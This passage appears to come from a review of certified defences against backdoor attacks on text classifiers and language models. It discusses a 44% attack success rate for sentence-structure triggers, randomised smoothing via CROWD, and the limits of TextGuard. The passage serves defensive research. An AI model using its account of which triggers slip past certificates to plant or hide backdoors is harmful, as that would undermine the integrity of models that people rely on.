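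Triggers based on sentence structure were harder to stop, with an ASR of 44% on the same posts. The certificate covers reordered words and a few insertions, but paraphrasing also replaces and deletes words. A change of style or topic could easily alter more than three or four words.

Another approach, randomised smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the results. *CROWD* (Sun, Sen and Ruan, 2024) adapts it to certify language models without access to their internal workings. Pichler and colleagues point out that smoothing certificates against backdoors cover only very small triggers, which random noise can obscure.

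TextGuard also requires the defender to control training. It can protect an organisation that trains a classifier on data from strangers, but not someone who has downloaded a finished model. Pei and colleagues leave that case to future work.
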